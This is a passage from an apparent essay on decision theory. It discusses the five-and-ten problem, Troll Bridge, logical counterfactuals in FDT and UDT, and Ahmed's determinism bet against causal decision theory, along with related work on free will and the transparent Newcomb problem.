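Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the rule wholly satisfactory. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version for them is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may raise the action's probability only infinitesimally above zero.

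### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule does not fully fix the five-and-ten problem. *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, with results due to Sam Eisenstat, on which agents repaired with the rule still fail. An agent wants to get past a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent.

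Arithmetic is consistent, as far as anyone can tell, so the agent could simply walk across. The agent in this example takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and it doesn't fall for the spurious proofs in five-and-ten. Yet it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the axioms prove "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It would cross only if it had also proved a better payoff from crossing.
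3. The two proofs can both be right only if the agent doesn't cross, so the axioms prove that it doesn't. By following its program, they also prove that it does. They are therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and wades through the stream.

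The agent's choice is understandable, because it can act only on what it can prove and can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. Its reasoning is stranger, because it should be unsure what would happen on the bridge but is certain of an explosion, as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

With probabilities, the choice itself looks like a mistake. Suppose the agent gives probability one to whatever its axioms prove, and follows the chicken rule by taking any action that has probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. An agent that saw a 1% risk of this should value crossing at

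0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8

and go ahead. But the same argument from Löb's theorem makes it certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would refuse even if the explosion cost it only a millionth of a unit.

Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent sometimes crosses at random to learn, the troll can treat that as another dumb reason for crossing. *Troll Bridge* also describes an agent that learns from both experience and proofs. It may cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument against crossing and never cross again.

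One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would mean proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. The reply compared the case to chess. A player considering a move should work out what follows on the board, not reason that only a lunatic would make the move and so the rest of her play would be terrible. Otherwise she might reject a good move just because she was already sure she wouldn't make it.

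Another reader objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as how it breaks ties. The reply was that one can adjust the troll to match those details. But a troll that responds to the agent's reasons no longer poses a fair problem in Slepnev's sense. The first version seems fair, since the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fact about arithmetic. That makes it harder to dismiss, though the agent's mistake there is more in its reasoning than in its choice.

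Spurious proofs can make an agent take the $5 if it lacks some form of the chicken rule, but a similar proof keeps an agent with the rule from crossing a safe bridge. *Troll Bridge* suggests that avoiding both errors may require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

### Implication, intervention and conditioning

Provable implication is the most precisely defined account of what would follow from an action not taken. It also lets the agent find its copies without help. With a halting oracle and the chicken rule, the agent takes the action it can prove best from its axioms, if there is one.

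It lacks a way to tell serious implications from silly ones. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested calling "if A, then B" silly when the easiest way to prove it is to disprove A or prove B. Slepnev replied that one could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another suggestion was to trust implications provable without looking at the agent's code, as in Newcomb's problem. But the agent's description of the universe may not separate its own code from everything else.

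FDT uses a causal diagram with an extra node for the output of the agent's decision function. Barnett gives its formula for expected utility, which in simpler notation is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(decision function outputs a)) × U(o)

where o ranges over outcomes. The agent treats this node as a CDT agent treats its own action, setting it to a and following the arrows forward. They lead to its own action and to anything else that depends on the function, such as a twin's action or a predictor's forecast.

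In the five-and-ten problem, setting the node to "take the $10" gives a payoff of 10, even if the agent already knows that it will take the $5, because the calculation doesn't use that fact. An FDT agent can also cross the bridge in the first version of Troll Bridge if the diagram has no arrow from the agent's decision to the consistency of arithmetic. Leaving out that arrow seems right, but FDT has no general rule for drawing such diagrams.

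One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples shows how much depends on such a rule. The agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With a node for the shared function and another for the random element, the diagram gives

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent cooperates. If the opponent were equally likely to match the agent, but only because it ran a different program with a rough model of how the agent thinks, FDT wouldn't settle whether to draw the arrow. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022) argues that real agents only approximate a decision theory, so even near-twins run slightly different algorithms, and an FDT agent may end up defecting.

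Dai prefers to avoid interventions. On his approach, the agent starts with probabilities for mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, including facts about its own output. It then conditions on the statement that its algorithm follows policy π:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | the algorithm follows π) × U(o)

This handles the opponent with the rough model more easily. If the agent's evidence suggests that the two match 80% of the time, the agent can use that figure without deciding which program depends on which. It also doesn't need to find its own algorithm in a diagram.

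The difficulty comes when the agent is certain that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability zero, so the formula for probabilities conditional on taking it gives 0 ÷ 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent that knows its own code always has this problem, because it gives probability one to every mathematical truth, including facts about what its code will do.

With a little uncertainty, the value is defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and in that case many other things would probably go wrong too. Going right therefore looks terrible, and if this is the agent's only reason for going left, it has made a mistake.

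The mistake can also persist in an agent that learns. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that gets its probabilities for mathematical statements from a simulated market of traders. A wealthy trader bets that some action would turn out badly. The agent avoids the action, so the bet is never settled and the trader can repeat it in the next round.

Forcing the agent to try every action occasionally would settle such bets, but the results can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as a one-off. If the applicant concludes that stealing is a good policy and adopts it, she won't get the job. Even if conditioning could avoid all these errors, the Troll Bridge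 problem would remain, because an agent that conditions must accept whatever it can prove about crossing.

### The philosophers' complaint

Philosophers have concentrated on FDT's intervention because it requires the agent to suppose something impossible. A decision function is a mathematical object, so its output for a given input couldn't have been different. On the standard semantics, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the closest possible worlds where its supposition holds. Here there are no such worlds, so every counterfactual of this kind is true, and together they give no reason to choose one action over another.

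Barnett turns this into an argument against FDT. Suppose action a is better than action b, and FDT recommends a. "The decision function outputs b" is then a contradiction, so in classical logic it implies that b has a wonderful outcome. FDT should therefore recommend b. The argument assumes that the consequences FDT considers are those that classical logic allows, which FDT's defenders needn't accept. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical, since people reason well enough about such suppositions. Barnett concedes that CDT also manages without an agreed analysis of causation.

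Some impossible suppositions seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein consider what would happen if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems right that internet encryption would then fail, and this would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP differ. But an intuition about one example doesn't give an agent a method to follow.

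In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable and arises less often than critics suppose. Most people don't know what their decision algorithm is, so they can read "if my algorithm chose one box" as "if I had an algorithm that chose one box", which is false for a two-boxer but not impossible. Barnett prefers the same reading. In a game against a twin, he assumes that whatever function the agent has, her twin has too.

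This removes the contradiction but leaves open what else to change. If I had a different algorithm, would a program that someone wrote to predict me also be different? The twin story specifies what else changes, but many other cases don't. Kocurek also accepts that an AI with access to its own source code may be certain which function it uses, and may have to reason directly from the impossible supposition.

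For those cases, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry that supposing the impossible would break the laws of probability. An agent who supposes that a statement and its negation are both true seems to give each a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. He replies that the agent may be using "not" in an unusual sense within the supposition. The theorist describing the agent can keep the ordinary sense, in which the probabilities still add up to 1.

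Kocurek then suggests that we can understand impossible suppositions in general as changes in how we interpret words. To find out what would follow from a supposition, the agent looks at interpretations that make it true and checks what else is true under them. Only some interpretations are reasonable, and he says that which ones are depends on the context. This is a limitation for this problem, because an agent that could choose the interpretation freely could justify almost any action.

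### Is there one correct set of counterfactuals?

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant wonder whether there is any correct answer. The five-and-ten problem looks easy to an outsider because the outsider has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine a different agent in its place. The agent can't observe this division. Still, Demski and Garrabrant don't think that calling counterfactuals subjective removes the puzzle, since people somehow manage to take the $10.

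Demski took the subjective view further in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), comparing counterfactuals to probabilities. Nobody needed to know the one correct probability of rain tomorrow to work out the axioms of probability, which only require a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Perhaps theorists should likewise stop looking for the correct procedure and ask which constraints a rational agent's counterfactual beliefs must satisfy.

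A minimal constraint is that if the agent does take an action, its counterfactual belief about that action must match what happens. Demski thinks this is too weak, and shows why with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and the large one $10 or nothing. The predictor is perfect, and p is the agent's probability that it will take one box. Two hypotheses give these payoffs:

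| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Contents don't depend on the choice | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| Contents depend on the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. Both hypotheses fit this result, since p is now 1. An agent that believes the first hypothesis will conclude that taking both boxes would have paid $11, and it can keep believing this because it never sees the result of the other choice in that round.

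Demski also argues that any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept but that is guaranteed to lose money. This seems to support EDT, but EDT fails in Troll Bridge. To resolve this, Demski proposes requiring the two kinds of expectation to agree in real situations without calculating one from the other, so that they can still differ in hypothetical ones.

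Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing the bridge are both 10. The argument from Löb's theorem starts by assuming that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. Its conditional expectation must then fall, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so it may still cross for a good reason. In that case the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore no longer make crossing bad, so the argument fails. Since the agent never finds such a proof, its two expectations never actually diverge.

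Demski hadn't constructed an agent of this kind when he wrote the post. One option he considers is to base counterfactual beliefs on bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action in question. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, such bets favour the second hypothesis whenever the agent's choice is uncertain. If p is ½, for example, one-boxing is worth $5 under the first hypothesis, but an agent that takes one box gets $10. But an agent can pass Troll Bridge only if the value of these bets doesn't automatically adjust to match a proof that an action has bad results. This means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, which Demski acknowledges is radical.

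Demski and colleagues also moved away from proof-based agents in their 2025 work on stability. They study agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier research on agents that must prove their actions acceptable. Demski's 2021 proposal concerns only action counterfactuals. Even if it succeeds, it won't make an agent pay in counterfactual mugging, and he lists updatelessness about logical facts as a separate unsolved problem.

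## A bet on the past: free will and choice under determinism

Slepnev's agent compares several options, but its code allows only one output, so the others are mathematically impossible. If determinism is true, people are in much the same position. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. When someone decides whether to raise her arm, only one option is consistent with the past and the laws, although she doesn't know which.

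Compatibilists think such a person could choose freely, and incompatibilists think she couldn't. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, are incompatibilists who believe that people do choose freely, and therefore that determinism is false. A well-known argument against compatibilism, the Consequence Argument, starts from the premise that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature. If these settle what she does, she doesn't control her actions either. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, compatibilists have traditionally replied by denying either that the past is fixed or that the laws are fixed, and both replies have drawbacks.

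Decision theory has its own version of the problem. A causal decision theorist compares options while holding constant whatever the agent can't affect. Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that this should include both the distant past and the laws. But under determinism, if both are held constant, the choice can't vary either. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet in which the better option depends on which of the two the agent stops holding constant.

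### Suzie's two bets

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
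| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes in determinism and also that she is free, at least in the sense that there is some point in asking what she should do. Ahmed calls this combination soft determinism. She can therefore be certain that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it, so Bet 1 is sure to lose $1 and Bet 2 is sure to win $1.

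CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. Nothing Suzie does now can affect what the world was like millions of years ago, so CDT uses the same probability of P, q, for both bets:

- Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of q. A bookmaker could offer a CDT agent this choice every day and collect a dollar each time.

The calculation is wrong because it gives weight to the $10 win and the $10 loss, neither of which can happen. Suppose that Suzie is in fact going to lower her hand. Under CDT, the value of raising it depends on what would happen if she did. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, that depends on possible worlds whose past matches ours until shortly before the choice. A "small miracle" then breaks the actual laws, perhaps by making a neuron fire, and her hand goes up. P concerns only the distant past and the actual laws,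 so it is still true in those worlds and Suzie wins $10. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 is really a bet, at ten to one, that something will break the laws of nature in the next few minutes, which Suzie is certain won't happen.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed thinks it makes a stronger case against CDT. Many philosophers defend two-boxing, whereas everyone he tried the bet on, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory didn't recommend Bet 1. The bet also requires belief only in determinism, which plenty of sensible people accept, rather than in a superhuman predictor.

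Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem. Ahmed imagines chancy laws and two new bets on a proposition Q about the past. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT recommends the first because it is $2 better either way. But someone who takes the first bet should be 20% confident of Q, and someone who takes the second should be 80% confident of it, so on average the first bet loses 20 cents and the second gains 20 cents.

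### The bet as a program

Ahmed designed his bet for the dispute between CDT and EDT, but one can apply Dai's procedure to it as well. With S standing for Suzie's decision procedure, the world program is roughly this:

```
World():
    P = (the past and the laws lead to S() = "Bet 2")
    if S() = "Bet 1":
        return 10 if P is true, otherwise -1
    if S() = "Bet 2":
        return 1 if P is true, otherwise -10
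```

To compute what the past and the laws determine, the program has to run the world forward to the present, including Suzie's deliberation. The line that computes P therefore runs S, just as the line that computes the predictor's forecast does in Newcomb's problem.

| Output of S | P | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | false | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | true | +$1 |

A UDT agent takes Bet 2. It would do the same if it updated, because Suzie has observed nothing that bears on P. An EDT agent also takes Bet 2, since lowering her hand is conclusive evidence for P.

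To reach this answer, a UDT agent keeps the past and the laws fixed, since both are part of the program, and supposes that they lead to a different result. This is a logical counterfactual, with the difficulties that spurious proofs exposed. Suzie's bet doesn't depend on resolving them. On Kocurek's milder reading, she asks what would be true if she had a different decision procedure. That would require a different past, but P would still match her choice.

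Schwarz describes a related case that is harder to judge. You have strong evidence for a deterministic theory L, and for the claim that L and the state of the early universe together imply that you will lower your arm. Lowering your arm signals that you accept both, and raising it signals that they aren't both true. You want your signal to be correct. If you raise your arm, the two claims can't both be true, so your signal is bound to be correct, whereas lowering it carries a small risk of error. Under EDT, you should therefore raise your arm, even though it seems that you should go with the evidence and lower it. A UDT agent that reasoned as it did in Suzie's case would also raise its arm. This may not be a mistake, since raising your arm does signal the truth, but it means acting against strong evidence about what you will do, which also happens in problems with transparent boxes.

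### Repairing the counterfactuals

Most causal decision theorists who discuss Suzie's bet want their theory to recommend Bet 2. One way to get this result is to revise the account of what would have been different if she had acted otherwise. Cian Dorr has argued that in a deterministic world the past would have been different, not the laws. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that CDT gives Ahmed's preferred answer if it uses counterfactuals of this kind.

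But Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that one can then adjust the bet. The new proposition is that the laws, combined with the state the world actually had yesterday, determine that the agent doesn't raise her arm. If she holds the laws constant and imagines a different past, this proposition has the same truth value whichever bet she considers, so the losing bet is again $9 better according to CDT.

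Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, keeps two judgements that seem natural: if you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws, and the universe would have begun in the same way. Under determinism, no possible world with the same laws and the same beginning contains a different choice. Schwarz worries about such proposals because it is unclear how to value an outcome that is incomplete or contradictory. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests adding impossible worlds to the usual account of counterfactuals, or describing the bets more carefully. Critics of FDT object that it has to reason about impossible suppositions, but determinism may force some causal decision theorists to do so too.

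### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, leave the counterfactuals alone and restrict which ones an agent should act on. In their example, Simone is a determinist who can bet on a proposition H about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident of H, so CDT values the bet at

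0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90

But she also knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she won't bet. If she bets, she can only lose $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win a car if H were true and she bet. They think this gives her no reason to bet, because she could win only by breaking a law of nature.

Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

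1. For each act, set aside any state of the world in which doing that act would break a law.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate causal expected utility in the usual way.

Simone's bet is then worth −$10, and she declines it. For Suzie, the first step leaves only "P is false" under Bet 1 and only "P is true" under Bet 2, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth +$1, and she takes Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the agent knows of no combination of choice and forecast that would break a law of nature, so the theory still recommends taking both boxes.

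It is less clear how certain the agent has to be. Suppose Suzie is only 99% sure that P and her choice will match, whichever bet she takes. On average, Bet 1 then loses 89 cents and Bet 2 gains 89 cents. If she may ignore only outcomes that are certain to break a law, she goes back to Bet 1 because of the remaining 1% of doubt. If high confidence is enough, someone has to choose a threshold. Sandgren and Williamson discuss both approaches without settling on one. UDT has no such sudden change. If mismatches come from random errors that are equally likely with either bet, a UDT agent takes Bet 2 whenever the chance of a match is above 10/11 (about 91%).

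Other causal decision theorists deny that Suzie faces a decision. Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson reply that under determinism his argument would apply to every choice. James Joyce's more careful version distinguishes Suzie's case from ordinary choices. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider rain and no rain, and neither of these determines what she does. But Suzie's payoffs depend on what determines her act, so on Joyce's view she is only trying to find out what she will do.

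Sandgren and Williamson answer with two people who face these payoffs:

| | State 1 (determines act B) | State 2 (determines act A) | State 3 (determines act A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Act B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain that State 2 holds, and Ian is practically certain that State 3 does. It seems Barbara should choose B and Ian should choose A. But if neither of them faces a decision, we can't use a theory of rational choice to recommend these options.

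### A mixture of the two theories

Kment's own solution starts from what he calls unaffected facts, which an agent's decision doesn't cause or influence. They include the laws and, if there is no backward causation, the past. If the agent is certain of such a fact, she should assume it when considering each option. Suzie is certain that P is true if and only if she lowers her hand, and this follows from the laws and the past. Supposing that she raises her hand while P is true would therefore break Kment's rule.

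He also argues that an agent should evaluate an option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. Put simply, his formula for an option A is

U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A if the facts determine the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A if they don't)

where w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they don't rule it out. Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and she follows EDT, which recommends Bet 2.

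Under this theory, an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on her beliefs about physics. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a convinced determinist takes one box, and someone certain that nothing determines her choice takes both. Even a slight suspicion of determinism is enough to justify taking one box, because EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by only $1,000. If w is the same for both options, the agent should take one box once w is above about 0.1%.

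Kment's view and UDT therefore often, but not always, recommend the same choice. His convinced determinist would follow EDT even with Neal's statistical predictor, whose forecasts may not depend on her decision procedure. She would also seem to inherit EDT's problem with the smoking gene. For a UDT agent, it matters whether the forecast or the gene depends on the agent's decision procedure, and determinism alone doesn't settle that.

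### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that causal decision theorists can't have the answers they want to both of two problems. In each, D is a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is probably true. In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand or denies it by not raising her hand, and wins a prize if she is right. She should surely endorse it. In the second, H is a proposition about the past that, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She receives $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem again, and causal decision theorists want the extra $1,000.

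Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out Elga's proof. If D and H are both true, the agent can't keep her hand down. If D is true and H is false, she can't raise it. That leaves these probabilities:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

She needs a > d + f to endorse D in the first problem. She needs a + b ≤ d to keep her hand down in the second, however small the extra sum is. Together these give d + f < a ≤ d − b, which implies b + f < 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so no agent can give both answers using the same probabilities.

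Fusco accepts the proof but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. As the agent leans towards an act, she becomes more confident that the past led her to it. In one of Fusco's examples, a good predictor has predicted whether you will go to Hoboken or Secaucus and has left money there, $10 if she predicted Hoboken or $15 if she predicted Secaucus. If you start out 75% sure that she predicted Hoboken, going there is worth $7.50 and going to Secaucus is worth $3.75. But if you board the bus to Secaucus, you come to expect the $15. On Fusco's view, you may choose either act, because each looks best once you are confident that you will do it. In the same way, Elga's agent can become more confident of H as she decides to raise her hand in the first problem, and less confident of H as she decides not to raise it in the second.

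This answers Elga's dilemma, but the same method doesn't work for Suzie, because Bet 1 is $9 better on CDT's calculation whatever probability she gives to P. As she becomes more confident that she will lower her hand, she becomes more confident of P, and so of the $10 that CDT associates with raising it.

### Choosing what was always true

UDT's early supporters suspected that CDT depended on a mistaken view of free will. abramdemski and JoshuaFox describe the CDT agent's decision as "magic", because nothing causes it in the agent's model of the world. They compare this with dualist theories of free will, which place the mind outside the physical world. They think EDT makes the opposite mistake by treating the agent as having causes but no effects. A UDT agent sees itself as an algorithm inside the world.

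The criticism of CDT is only partly fair. People can cut the links into an action as a way of calculating without believing that actions have no causes. An engineer can ask what would happen if a valve were open while knowing that something must cause it to open. Suzie believes in determinism throughout, but she still loses a dollar if she follows CDT, because it makes her ignore what she knows about the link between her choice and the past.

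Drescher was more interested in showing that a machine can choose. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argues that choice requires neither an exception to determinism nor randomness, and in his book *Good and Real* he sketches computational models of choice. Yudkowsky, also a compatibilist, holds that physics determines what people do, but that people are part of physics, so their decisions are part of that process.

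If Suzie is free to take either bet, and P is true only if she takes Bet 2, then in some sense she is free to settle whether P is true. Proponents of the Consequence Argument consider this conclusion absurd, but a compatibilist can accept it. Suzie can't change the past, in the sense that nothing about 10 million BC was one way before she chose and another way afterwards. But under determinism she can't change the future in that sense either. She can still decide what to have for dinner tomorrow, even though the answer was always fixed. A compatibilist who calls this control over the future needs some reason not to call it control when the fact is in the past.

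The obvious reason is that her choice causes tomorrow's dinner and doesn't cause anything in 10 million BC. Ahmed considers a theory that would remove this difference by counting as a cause anything an agent could use to bring something about. Suzie's choice would then cause P, and even CDT would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed objects that on this theory everyone's actions would cause all the past events that determined them, which he thinks stretches the word "cause" too far. UDT's calculation uses only the fact that P would be true under one output of the procedure and false under the other, whether or not that relation counts as causation or even control.

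This supposed control over the past is also very limited. The dinosaurs died out whichever hand Suzie raises. The past differences that go with her choice are mostly in tiny arrangements of particles, which would matter to no one without Billy's bet.

### Options in a world that allows only one

If only one choice is possible, it's unclear what an agent compares it with. In *Decisions*, Chris Leong traces the confusion to three beliefs that can't all be true: that our choices are not settled in advance, that the state of the world at the moment of choice doesn't depend on what we choose, and that each state of a brain leads to only one choice. Leong gives up the first. But then no one could have chosen differently, and every decision looks trivial.

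He answers by adding a constructed world for each of the other options. Each world must be consistent, so its past must lead to the choice made in it. The agent then ranks these worlds, as if someone outside all of them were selecting one. In Newcomb's problem, one world contains a one-boxer with $1,000,000 and the other a two-boxer with $1,000. In Suzie's case, she loses $1 in one world and gains $1 in the other.

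Leong thinks that the imagined outsider can have the free will we ordinarily believe in without bringing the paradox back, because Omega predicts the person inside the world, not the outsider. He admits that this still relies on the ordinary idea of choice, and doubts that we can do without it. He also leaves open how to construct the worlds, and whether comparing options with different pasts is fair. These are serious gaps, because the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by constructing a bad picture of what would follow from taking the $10.

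The difficulty is worse for an agent that knows its own code. Suppose a robot learns that its code is program A, considers actions X and Y, and takes X. Later it runs A on the same inputs and finds that A always returns X. If the robot had taken Y, A would have returned a different output for the same inputs, which is impossible. Yet the robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y.

One solution is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that once the robot has acted, there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before it acted, it didn't know which action it would take, so it could reason from "if I take Y" without contradiction. Slepnev's agent fits this view because it uses if-then statements only while it is choosing. But this view makes what counts as possible depend on who is asking and when, so an observer who already knows what A returns can't use the robot's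 earlier reasoning to judge whether it chose well. Spurious proofs also remain a danger.

The alternative is to let the source code depend on the policy. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, its program would have been B instead of A, and it would have read B. The supposition is then consistent, but it requires the programmers to have written B, so something earlier must also have been different.

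This can go badly wrong if the agent takes it literally. For example, a robot that has often chosen between left and right may have learned that left always pays $10 and right pays $5. It then asks what sort of world would contain a robot that goes right after all that experience. The most likely answer might be a very strange world in which right pays $100, and the robot might go right for that reason. The counter-argument is that it would be even stranger for the same program, designed to maximise money, to pick the smaller sum. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither provides a rule for how much else about the world to change when considering a different choice.

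Under both approaches, Suzie should take Bet 2, but they differ over updating. Counterfactual nonrealism fits most naturally with an agent that reasons from everything it has learned, and such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. If what the agent observes about itself depends on its whole policy, it makes more sense to choose between whole policies, as UDT does.

### If the result is fixed, why deliberate?

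A fatalist might say all this effort is pointless, because if the past has already settled which bet Suzie takes, she will take it whether or not she thinks about it. Weirich's student reasoned similarly about studying for his exam.

But the earlier events that determine her choice may do so by making her think, so determinism doesn't imply that she will take the same bet whether or not she thinks. In *Good and Real*, Drescher compares choosing with the spinning of a motor. A motor still turns when its movement was determined in advance, and in the same way a person still chooses. Slepnev's agent takes one box because it searches through proofs. A program that skipped the search would be a different program and might take both boxes.

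The fatalist can reply that the past also settled whether Suzie deliberates. That is true under determinism, but it gives Suzie no reason to stop deliberating, since the past would also have settled that she stopped. To argue that she might as well not bother, the fatalist has to compare what happens if she thinks with what happens if she doesn't. That comparison is itself deliberation, and in Suzie's case it favours thinking, because she loses a dollar if she decides that nothing matters and raises her hand.

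In 2017, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, Rob Bensinger published edited excerpts from a correspondent's email and Nate Soares's replies. The post's title, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, sums up a similar view. Only one of Suzie's options is consistent with the past and the laws, and by reasoning well she makes losing a dollar inconsistent with them.

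The objection does show that deliberation requires some ignorance. Suzie can treat both bets as open because she doesn't know which one the past has led her to. If she were already certain she would raise her hand, she would find it hard to keep weighing the alternative. UDT agents have the same limitation. Slepnev's agent avoids trouble only because it can't prove what it will do before it has finished choosing.

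### What the theory leaves open

UDT needs outcomes to depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns, and it needs some way to work out that dependence before the agent knows the result. It doesn't need determinism. A world program can include coin tosses, and a predictor can make random errors, as long as outcomes still depend on the procedure. Leong remarks that quantum mechanics would replace fixed outcomes with fixed probabilities, which he doesn't think would make anyone freer. One of his readers objected that quantum mechanics refutes determinism altogether. A UDT agent could accept either view and still take one box from a predictor that runs its code.

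A libertarian about free will has more reason to resist the theory. If nothing before the moment of choice settles what a person will do, a predictor can't work it out by running her decision procedure in advance. It could succeed only by relying on statistical patterns or on causes that influence her choice without settling it. UDT could still recommend two-boxing against such a predictor, but its distinctive arguments would no longer apply to her, though they would still apply to computer programs.

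The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against confusing the claim that free will is compatible with determinism with the claim that moral responsibility is. A person's view of responsibility depends partly on her ethical views, including what she thinks responsibility is. UDT ranks policies by how well they do, so if Suzie takes Bet 1, she makes a mistake by UDT's standard, but that doesn't settle whether she deserves blame.

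UDT doesn't prove compatibilism either. Like Ahmed, its supporters assume that it makes sense to advise an agent whose choice the past has already settled. An incompatibilist can agree that Bet 2 pays better and that a well-designed agent would take it, but still deny that Suzie is free. Kment takes no side on whether determinism rules out freedom, even though under his theory determinists should choose differently from everyone else.

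## Transparent boxes and the bomb: acting against what one sees

Suzie had seen nothing relevant to her bet, so updating made no difference to her choice. Updating makes a large difference in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees whether the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing before choosing whether to take only that box or both.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, because their choice doesn't affect the contents or give them new evidence about what is inside, and the small box always adds $1,000.

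### Four policies and two rules for filling the box

The agent can let its choice depend on what it sees, so it has four policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names them after the people who would follow them:

- A one-boxer takes only the large box, full or empty.
- A two-boxer takes both boxes, whether the large one is full or empty.
- A conformist takes only the large box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty.
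- A rebel takes both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty.

A predictor can't simply fill the large box for everyone who will take it alone. If it fills the rebel's box, the rebel takes both, and if it leaves the box empty, the rebel takes only that one. With the conformist, the predictor is right either way. It therefore needs a rule about which case to consider. Under the full-box rule, it fills the large box if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Under the empty-box rule, it fills the box if the agent would take it alone on seeing it empty. If the predictor never errs, the payoffs are:

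| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

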